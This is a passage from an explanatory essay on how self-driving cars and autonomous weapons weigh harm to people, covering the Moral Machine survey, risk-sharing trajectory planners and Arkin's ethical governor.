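2. Male doctor, female doctor, female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive
3. Large woman, large man, homeless person, old man, old woman
4. Dog, criminal, cat

Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an ordinary adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The homeless person ranked below the executives but above the dog, and the criminal ranked below the dog. Goodall, quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, called putting dogs ahead of criminals unethical.

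The ranking compares how often visitors spared each character when it was alone against a random mix of others, so it does not show that most people would kill a criminal to save a dog. A lone character often faced a larger group, and many visitors probably sacrificed it to save more lives, whoever it was. This may also explain why the cat's disadvantage looks small compared with the strong general preference for humans over pets.

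Even so, the ranking shows what can happen when a designer puts people and animals on a single scale instead of giving people strict priority.

A car that used this ranking would also need to identify criminals. The website identified them with certainty, but a camera cannot detect whether someone has a criminal conviction. Software that matched faces against a police database could supply the label, so the car's makers would have a reason to include it.

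Awad and colleagues did not recommend such a car. In their supplementary material they write, "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". They describe the survey as a way to find out what the public expects, and warn that policymakers should not treat it as the final word.

### Three groups of countries

The team compared 130 countries that each had at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine effects for each country and used software to group countries with similar results. Three groups emerged:

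| Group | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, higher status, women and the fit; much weaker preference for humans over pets |

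The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three groups, but respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status.

Sample sizes ranged from 101 respondents in one country to 448,125 in another. Most visitors who gave their details were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, the strongest effects hardly changed. That is reassuring, but reweighting works only if, for example, the few older women who visited the site think like those who did not.

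### Turning choices into a value of life

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 volunteers in Osnabrück, Germany, make similar choices while wearing headsets and driving a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle came out of the fog in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The obstacles could be people, animals, objects or groups. Drivers could change lanes but not brake, and had either four seconds or one second to decide.

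The team then gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", chosen so that the numbers together predicted the drivers' choices as well as possible. Leaving aside a small tendency to stay in the starting lane, the chance that a driver saves A and hits B depends only on the difference between their values:

chance of saving A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the formula gives

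1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.64) = 65.5%.

Drivers should therefore save the boy in about two out of three such choices. If the two values were equal, the chance would be 50%.

A single scale cannot reproduce every pattern in people's choices. A more detailed model, with a separate number for each pair of obstacles, placed a goat above a boar, a boar above a deer, and a deer above a goat, which no single ranking can represent. The single scale also gave men a slightly higher value than women, although drivers with four seconds hit the man in four of the five direct choices between the two. These results may be noise, because each pair appeared only about six times at each speed. On choices held back for testing, the single scale was slightly more accurate than the detailed model (91.6% against 89.3%).

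An even simpler model did almost as well with just five values: one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups of people or animals. It predicted 91.2% of the choices without distinguishing a boy from a man or a dog from a deer, and it did better on the team's statistical test because it needed fewer numbers. The researchers had expected differences between individual people to matter, and still think a larger study would show them. But engineers have no good reason, based on these data, to add age to the software, even if their only aim is to imitate human drivers.

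Drivers with one second to decide mistakenly hit the only obstacle instead of taking the empty lane in 12.0% of cases, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that software could do better under such pressure. That is a good argument for letting software carry out a decision quickly, but it does not settle which decision that should be.

### Why the values are not moral weights

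The value-of-life scales from Sütfeld and colleagues measure how consistently people choose between victims, not how much more they value one than another. The scales therefore cannot help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person, although Sütfeld and colleagues suggest they could.

Suppose 99% of drivers save a person rather than a dog. The difference in value is then about 4.6, whether those drivers think a person is worth two dogs or a million. The ratio between two values is also meaningless. The boy's value is 1.3 times the man's, but adding 10 to every value would shrink that ratio to 1.05 without changing any of the predictions.

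To find a moral weight, researchers would have to vary the risks, for example by asking how small the danger to a person must be before drivers will accept it to save a dog. The answer could be used in a weighted sum, though it would still only show what the drivers were willing to do.

A second Osnabrück experiment used human figures of different ages and groups of different sizes. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* that the drivers broadly tried to minimise overall harm, and offered this as a guideline for self-driving cars. In a commentary on the first experiment, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) objected to using human judgements to settle how manufacturers should program cars to distribute harm. In their *Response* (2018), Sütfeld and colleagues described their study as a contribution to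 the discussion.

Virtual-reality headsets seem to make little difference to people's decisions. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual driving with written questions and got very similar decisions. Both methods made people choose a victim, so this agreement does not show that people want cars to choose one in the same way.

### Letting the votes decide

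Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including Awad, proposed using people's answers to the Moral Machine to make decisions. Their system learns a model of each voter's preferences from that person's choices, then combines the models into one. When a dilemma arises, even one the voters have not seen, the combined model estimates how they would compare the options, and the machine picks the winner.

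*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) quotes the aim of automating decisions "by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas", even without agreed moral principles. This approach is appealing because cars need some rule, and philosophers may never agree on such principles. A vote also takes the decision away from the carmaker, which might otherwise favour its own customers.

The trouble starts when the voters have a slight preference about people. Suppose 55% of them would spare an executive and 45% a homeless person. (These numbers are invented.) Here is what three rules would do in 100 crashes where the car must hit one or the other, if each is equally likely to be in its path:

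| Rule | Homeless people killed | Executives killed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | About 50 | About 50 |
| Copy one voter, picked at random each time | About 55 | About 45 |
| Follow the majority | 100 | 0 |

Majority voting turns a slight preference into a certainty, so although nearly half the voters wanted to save the homeless person, their votes never change the outcome. A carmaker could install the combined model in every car it sells, which could endanger far more people than a single human driver who shared the majority's prejudice.

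People in a low-ranked group may also cast few of the votes. Old men and women ranked just above the dog, and most visitors whose ages are known were in their twenties and thirties. Awad and colleagues report that older respondents also preferred to spare the young, but they defined "older" as the oldest quarter of those who gave their age. In such a young sample, many of that quarter were probably well below retirement age.

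Holding a separate vote in each country would respect local differences. But people in more unequal countries more strongly prefer to save people of high status, so the system would tend to protect poor pedestrians least where inequality is greatest.

An engineer could remove age, sex, fitness and status from the data before combining the votes. The public would then decide only on factors such as the number of lives at stake, jaywalking and whether to swerve. This would prevent the worst results, but somebody other than the voters would have to decide which preferences to remove.

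### When equal treatment is an option

The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's ranking of people resulted from making visitors choose between them. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to say which of two groups a car should save, while the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

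Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Both answers can be sincere, because a person who thinks sex should not matter may still use a convention such as "women and children first" when forced to choose. When millions of these forced choices are added together, they look like a preference for ranking people.

Bigman and Gray also imagine the website making visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants cars to favor one race.

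Awad and colleagues, the original team, object to the wording in their reply to Bigman and Gray (2020). The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They point out that the third answer could just as accurately have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had themselves tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

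The reply also presents unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people whose settings the team analysed, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. Yet the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accept that those earlier choices may reflect a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

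The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Anyone who left it there appeared to confirm the ranking. For one of the factors, only about a third of these people moved the slider. The pattern was similar among those who moved it, so the starting position cannot fully explain the results. But they had also just chosen victims in 13 dilemmas, which may have influenced where they moved it.

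The two teams now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither has good evidence that people want cars to rank victims by sex, fitness or status, though age is a more difficult case.

### Children and the elderly

Bigman later returned to the question with the philosopher Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, the legal scholar who defends counting lives. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), they argue that "treat them equally" is too vague to program. The instruction rules out choosing by age or sex, but it doesn't determine which way the car should steer.

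They therefore gave 102 participants a third option that specified what the car would do. It would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Each participant answered all nine combinations of these three rules with dilemmas about sex, status and age. These are the shares who chose to ignore the characteristic, beside the results from Bigman and Gray's more neutral wording:

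| Characteristic | Bigman and Gray, neutral wording | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The new study supports the earlier finding on sex and status but not on age. Most answers to the age dilemma favoured saving the child, even though participants could choose an impartial option. With the original, gentler wording, 77.3% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat young and old equally. The new sample of 102 is small, and the team warns that the different wording makes comparison difficult. Still, support for ignoring age was lower when the questions were more explicit about what ignoring it involves.

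Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, chosen in 76% of cases, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. Paulo and colleagues think people like it because nobody deliberately decides to kill. It is also the easiest to build, because the car needs no information about the victims and no lottery, which Bendel also rejects.

But staying on course can kill more people than swerving. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and her child. Staying on course kills both, swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother. Choosing at random among all three paths would still kill both a third of the time, so they suggest ruling out the path that kills both and choosing at random between the other two. Choosing this way means counting people without ranking them, so anyone who objects to counting has to explain why both should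 die. The usual objection, that the car sacrifices someone who was safe, doesn't apply because both were already in its path.

### Rare crashes and popular opinions

Most crashes do not resemble these dilemmas. A car usually has working brakes, cannot predict with certainty who will die, and may misidentify a child as an adult. Awad and colleagues left out such uncertainty to keep the experiment manageable. The researchers also agreed, in an interview with Inside Science, that driverless cars will seldom face such life-or-death choices. Azim Shariff, one of the team, replied that the cars will constantly make decisions that shift risk from some people to others. He is right, but the survey did not cover small risks. Someone who would save a child in a certain crash might not want cars to pass every elderly cyclist more closely to give children more room.

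The more basic objection is that a popular weight can still be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out that anyone who uses the survey to test whether a machine decides correctly is treating opinions as moral facts. A regulator who learned that most visitors would sacrifice a homeless person would still have learned nothing about what that person deserves.

Public opinion also matters because people who hate a rule may refuse to buy the cars or allow them on the road. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to give children special protection should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. That is a reason for a government to explain its rule carefully, and perhaps to slow cars down near schools.

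People can also approve of one kind of car but prefer to buy another. In earlier research by Shariff and two of his co-authors with nearly 2,000 people, participants said that a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put its passengers first.

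## A driving algorithm that shares out risk

Carmakers have a reason to put passengers first, because many people would rather buy a car that does. Such a car might drive closer to cyclists to stay well away from lorries, which are more likely to injure its passengers. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) designed a trajectory planner, the part of a driving system that compares possible paths and picks one, to distribute risk more fairly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023) describes how it works. Unlike the Moral Machine, the planner also covers the small risks of ordinary driving, such as the risk of passing close to a bicycle.

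### From a path to a risk

Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds. It then estimates the risk that each path puts on each road user:

risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm.

A neural network predicts a range of likely positions for each of the other road users, and the planner uses these to calculate the probability that the car will hit them at each moment. The planner treats the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path. This calculation allows for uncertainty about where people will go but not about what the sensors have detected, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the classifier has mistaken a child for a dog.

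The harm estimate starts with physics. Suppose A and B collide, with masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. A's speed then changes by

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by only 2.4 km/h. A second formula converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

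H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The team fitted the constants to American crash records, so that H is roughly the probability of at least a serious injury. They used one set of constants for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. In the records, a blow to the driver's side looks worse than one to the passenger side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team gave both sides the same value so that the planner would not favour drivers over the passengers next to them.

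The estimate therefore uses mass, speed, angle, area of impact and whether a person is inside a vehicle. The team deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life. It also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the measure does not separate deaths from other serious injuries. This does not fit well with German law, which gives human life the highest priority.

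### Four principles and a cap

The planner scores each path on four principles:

| Principle | How the planner calculates the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| Total risk (J_B) | Add up everyone's risk and divide by the number of road users, n |
| Equality (J_E) | Add up the differences in risk between each pair of road users and divide by the number of pairs |
| Protection of the worst-off (J_M) | Take the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
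| Responsibility (J_R) | Multiply each person's risk by their share of responsibility, r, and add up the results |

The power γ shrinks the harm figure, which would otherwise swamp the others because it ignores how unlikely the harm is. The designers choose a weight w for each of the first three principles. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the planner, gives the complete formula:

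risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B ÷ n) J_R.

In normal driving, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and lost time and picks the path with the lowest total. Because the formula divides risk by the number of road users, a cyclist in danger on a quiet road raises the average risk ten times as much as the same cyclist on a street with ten times as many road users, nearly all of them safe. The penalty for lost time is the same in both places, so the formula gives the cyclist less protection on the busy street when a riskier path would save time. The worst-off term is an exception because it does not use an average.

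Before scoring the possible paths, the planner discards any that put somebody above a maximum acceptable risk, provided that at least one other path remains. If every path exceeds this cap, the planner scores them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and time. In one simulation, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with lorries approaching. It overtook when there was no cap, but a cap of one in ten million kept it behind the scooter without the need for a specific rule about overtaking.

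### A survey to set the weights

The 2022 paper leaves the weights to public debate. For the thesis, Geisslinger estimated them with an online survey of nine questions about two anonymous people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way. Respondents who care most about equality should pick the second option, and those who want to avoid the worst injury should pick the first.

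Participants knew nothing about the two people except their risks, so they could not favour children or executives. They also had no stake in the outcome. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fair rules when they do not know which position they will occupy.

The answers of 247 people gave average weights of about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. Some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the principles describe these people's choices fairly well. But most participants were men in their twenties, mainly from Germany, and their individual weights differed widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise and not a consensus. The questions also involved risks of 20% or 80%, far higher than those of overtaking a bicycle.

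Paulo and Kirchmair, who studied whether people want cars to ignore age and status, have since written a book on the subject. According to Hölzer's review of the book, *Enter Technico* (2025), they argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars save. A survey like the Munich one lets the public have a say in the principles without having to rank people.

### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose that a car is driving between a cyclist and a lorry. Path A runs closer to the cyclist, and path B runs closer to the lorry. (The risks are invented and far higher than in normal traffic.)

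| | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passenger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Path B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0 |

Path A has slightly lower total risk, while path B spreads the risk more equally. B also better protects the worst-off if that means the person at the highest risk, since the highest risk falls from 0.010 on A to 0.006 on B. But the Munich planner's worst-off term depends only on how severe the greatest harm is. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, the term is equal for both, even if B makes that injury less likely.

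Leaving that term and responsibility aside, the survey's weights give

path A: 0.53 × 0.0055 + 0.12 × 0.009 = 0.0040

path B: 0.53 × 0.0060 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.0032.

The car takes path B. Equality determines the choice despite its low weight, because the paths differ much more in equality than in total risk.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) argues that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other, as summarised in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). The planner's weights are there to settle such conflicts, so conflict alone is not a flaw. But no ethical theory supplies the weights, and some choices of weight lead to results that nobody would defend.

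Equal weights, which the team used in its published simulations, are one example. Suppose the cyclist's risk stays at 0.010 while the passenger's rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Nobody is better off, but the average risk plus the difference in risk falls from 0.0145 to 0.0105, so these two terms together favour the more dangerous path. Philosophers call this levelling down. With these formulas, it happens whenever the weight for equality is more than half the weight for total risk. The survey's weights avoid it because the weight for equality, 0.12, is less than half the weight for total risk, 0.53.

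### Adding a dog

The thesis states that the planner does not consider animals, and suggests them as a subject for future work. The harm formula measures only injuries to people, so it gives zero weight to harm to a dog in the road.

Suppose that path A also puts a risk of 0.1 on a dog, path B puts none on it, and the car minimises total risk. If a dog's harm counts for a share d of a person's, the two paths are equal when

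0.011 + 0.1 × d = 0.012,

which gives d = 0.01. Any higher weight switches the choice to B. A designer who thinks a dog matters one-fiftieth as much as a person would therefore have the car raise the total risk to people by 0.001 to protect the dog. If a person counts as much as 1,000 dogs, the car still takes path A for one dog, but 11 dogs in the same danger would switch it to B.

Strict priority for people prevents the switch. The software compares the human totals first and, because 0.011 is less than 0.012, takes path A however many dogs are in the way. Treating human risks below one in a million as zero would not help the dog either, because the gap between the two paths is a thousand times that threshold.

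What happens to the dog also depends on how the software combines the risks to people. Under the survey's weights, the car takes path B because it spreads risk more equally among people, and this happens to spare the dog. A cap of 0.008 on each person's risk would have the same effect, because it rules out path A.

An engineer who wanted to protect animals would have to keep them out of the equality term. A low weight makes a dog's risk count as very small, so endangering the dog makes the weighted risks more equal, which the formula favors. On path B, with a dog weight of 0.01, the average difference between the three weighted risks is 0.004 if the dog is safe. If the dog's risk is 0.6, its weighted risk is 0.006, the same as each person's, and the difference disappears.

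### What happened in 2,000 simulations

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a standard planner that ignores risk and a self-protecting planner that considers only the risk to its own car. They left out responsibility because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car.

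In the published test, with equal weights, the Munich planner put its own car at about the same risk as the self-protecting planner did, and others at less risk. Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and also tested each principle alone. The figures below add up the estimated harm in all the simulated crashes, with 1 as the maximum for one road user in one crash:

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
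|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Self-protecting | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Munich planner, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Even the self-protecting planner caused far less harm to others than the standard one, because a car that avoids a collision also protects whoever it would have hit. The Munich planner more than halved the self-protecting planner's harm to pedestrians and cyclists, from 3.41 to 1.50. But it increased harm to its own passengers by 0.51 and to people in other vehicles by 1.07, about twice as much.

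Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists, and slightly better for everyone together, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risks at all. The worst-off principle did badly on its own, and pedestrians and cyclists fared worse under it than under the self-protecting planner. A likely reason is that the principle ignores probability, so a car may avoid a very unlikely severe crash by accepting a likely one that is only slightly milder.

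These differences come from few crashes. Two or three collisions with pedestrians could account for the whole gap between 3.41 and 1.50. The scenes were also much more dangerous than normal traffic.

The cap had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the self-protecting and the Munich planner. A cap of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a stricter cap of one in a million it was 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that harm rose under the stricter cap because the simulated traffic does not react, so slowing down or stopping can cause a crash.

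### Later planners and the road

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating all risks from its own car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. Its sensors have a clear view, so it estimates a low risk, but the other driver has not seen it and may be about to change lanes.

Their own planner also estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements. It can minimise the risk from the car's perspective, the risk from everyone else's, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenes, using the average instead of the car's own perspective raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, the car waited for an approaching vehicle instead of turning in front of it. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall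 result, because it put the car in much more danger for little further benefit to them.

The percentages are the planner's own estimates of risk, not counts of crashes. The team manually set how well other road users could predict the car. They compared the new method with a self-protecting version of the same planner, so the comparison does not show that the new method is better than the one from Munich.

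Other engineers can already build planners with their own weights. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses FrenetiX, an open-source planner that generates short paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. The user defines the cost function, which typically includes a penalty for unacceptable risk.

The Munich software is also open source, and TUM (2023) announced that researchers would test it on the street in EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. The thesis, accepted in April 2024, still describes street tests as future work. One obstacle is speed, because the prototype has to choose a new path every 0.1 seconds but needs about 0.27 seconds to assess 100 paths on a single laptop processor core, or 2.7 milliseconds per path. Faster code and parallel processing could probably solve this, since the planner can assess the paths separately.

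### Responsibility as a weight

The planner does not use age, sex or status, but it can still give people unequal weight. The total-risk and responsibility terms combine into

(w_B ÷ n) × the sum of (1 − r) × risk for each road user.

The factor 1 − r is a moral weight. If the software assigns a pedestrian 90% responsibility for a possible collision, that pedestrian's risk counts a tenth as much in this sum as the risk of someone with no responsibility. The pedestrian's risk keeps its full weight in the equality and worst-off terms.

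In the cyclist example, the car took path B. If the cyclist had jumped a red light and the software set r above about three-quarters, the car would take path A and pass closer to the cyclist.

To assign responsibility, the software works out the area that each road user can reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for it. The amount of responsibility is supposed to depend on how serious the violation is, but the team has not set any values. The team keeps r below 1 so that the car never ignores anyone entirely and never gains by putting a responsible person in more danger.

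Geisslinger and colleagues hope that giving less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But a lower weight cannot deter a small child who has never heard of the rule. The team also concedes that the software may not detect when someone has a good excuse, such as running for their life. German law does not settle whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic, so a manufacturer could not be sure that applying the lower weight in an unavoidable crash is legal.

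The planner also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however well their drivers behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. This is easy to defend when the choice is between a lorry and a bicycle, but a courier who has to drive a heavy van for work would count for slightly less than somebody in a small car, even if both drive perfectly.

The planner also does not know how many people are in each vehicle, so it seems to treat a full bus as one road user, like a single cyclist. In a choice between the two, minimising total risk would not mean harming as few people as possible.

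### Frailty and years of life

In the Munich planner, being vulnerable mostly means having no vehicle around you. Age could in principle affect the result through mass, because children are lighter than adults, but the effect would be tiny. In the collision at 50 km/h, a 25-kilogram child's speed changes by 49.2 km/h, compared with 47.6 km/h for the adult.

A more accurate harm estimate would account for age, because older people are more likely to die from the same impact. If, as before, a collision has a 10% chance of killing a 30-year-old and a 30% chance of killing an 80-year-old, a planner using this estimate would steer towards the younger person, the opposite of what most visitors to the Moral Machine preferred.

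An earlier proposal, Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, first published in 2014, also scores each path with a weighted sum but has different consequences for age. To set the severity of each outcome, Goodall suggested starting from medical estimates of the value of life.

Some medical estimates count the years of life that a treatment can save, adjusted for their quality. If the younger person can expect another 50 years and the older one another 8, the choice of measure decides whom the car endangers:

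| What the software measures | 30-year-old | 80-year-old | The car steers towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without regard to age | Equal | Equal | Neither in particular |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.3 | The 30-year-old |
| Expected years of life lost | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | The 80-year-old |

A hospital usually uses such estimates to decide which treatments to offer, and it does not injure the patients it turns away. A car that used them would direct danger at people with less time to live. The value-of-life scales from the virtual driving experiments cannot replace these estimates, because the scales are not moral weights.

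The Munich team avoids both kinds of ranking by leaving age out. As a result, its planner underestimates the danger to frail pedestrians, including in ordinary traffic, where the car could give them more room without endangering anyone else.

### Claims of different strength

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, each road user has a claim on the car to be kept safe, and some claims are stronger than others. When the car cannot satisfy every claim, it uses a decision rule to balance them. Experts identify in advance which facts matter morally, such as whether somebody is the car's passenger.

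The researchers reject the idea that such a car reasons morally. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet people would rightly see its behaviour as discrimination, so its designers have to restrict what it does.

The theory does not commit designers to one view of whose claim is stronger. Suppose a designer multiplies each person's risk by the strength of their claim and adds up the results. If the passenger's claim has a strength of 1, the car switches from path A to path B when the cyclist's claim is stronger than 1.25:

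0.010 × 1.25 + 0.001 = 0.006 × 1.25 + 0.006.

The harm estimate already accounts for the cyclist having no airbag, so a designer who used that to justify the stronger claim would be counting it twice.

The method can also rank people openly. Evans and colleagues give the example of a possible rule that always puts the safety of child pedestrians before that of passengers. Many people would support this rule, but it gives children more weight because of their age, which German law forbids in an unavoidable crash.

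*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which the software ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. The car takes path B if the cyclist is ranked first and path A if the passenger is. Applied literally, this method means that even the smallest reduction in risk to the person ranked first justifies any amount of danger to those ranked lower.

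## Weapons software that weighs civilian deaths

Unlike driving software, which tries to avoid harming anyone, a weapon is supposed to harm its target. Its ethical decision module therefore has to determine whom the weapon may attack and how many other deaths to allow. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a module between 2007 and 2009 with funding from the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

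### How the governor works

The governor stands between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can block an attack or change how the weapon carries it out, but it never proposes one.

In the first step, the governor applies a set of rules. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and hold on every mission. Others come from the orders for one mission, such as a ban on attacking outside a certain area. If an attack would break any prohibition, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator. An attack that breaks no prohibition still needs a rule that requires it. Each rule has a description in plain language, much like the notes on Bendel's decision trees. Changing a rule taken from the laws of war requires a second person's permission.

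The second step deals with proportionality. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The governor turns this comparison into a calculation. For each available way of carrying out the attack, it estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings, and it looks for the way that does the least harm and is still likely to succeed. It then checks the result against a table:

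| Military importance of the target | Most unintended harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's team made up these values to test the software. Even so, the last row shows a weakness of the method. "High" is the top category, so for the most important targets the second step permits any amount of harm, and only the prohibitions limit it. No target is important enough to justify hitting a hospital, but civilians outside protected buildings have no such guarantee.

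### Two simulated missions

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone programmed to attack any enemy it identified, so if the drone spared one, the governor was the reason.

In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its rules classed the cemetery as cultural property. The soldiers would have lost this protection once they left.

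In the other test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected every option that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy was not an important target, so the table allowed only limited harm, and killing the taxi's occupants fell within that limit. The word "low" makes it easy to overlook that somebody has to decide how many deaths it covers.

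These tests show that the software can follow its rules, but not that a machine can recognise an enemy, because both tests began with a target the drone had already identified correctly. Arkin's team described accurate identification as a major assumption of the research.

The governor remained a prototype in a simulator, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon meant to use it. Hyman quotes Arkin in *Communications of the ACM* as saying that researchers hand in such a project "and get little or no feedback". Arkin kept working on the problem. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for judging whether an autonomous weapon is legally and ethically ready for use.

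### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

Arkin argues that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who sees something move in a doorway may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot has no life to protect and can hold its fire until it has better information. It also would not seek revenge for a friend's death. Arkin has cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Routledge's page for his 2009 book raises the possibility of robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity".

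The argument about fear is a good reason to take soldiers out of danger, but it gives weaker support for letting software make the decision, because someone who controls a drone from another continent has no need to shoot first either.

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey answered Arkin in a 2010 journal article, *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (cited in Lucas 2021). His first objection is that software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. A camera may detect a person with a rifle, but that person might be a shepherd guarding a flock or a fighter trying to surrender. The law largely defines a civilian as anyone who is not a fighter, so programmers have no list of features for the software to detect.

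Arkin replies that the governor does not have to identify everyone. Commanders set a minimum level of certainty before the mission, and the weapon doesn't fire below that level, though it may try to get a better view. This works only if the certainty figure is accurate, which it was not for the eagle cameras in California.

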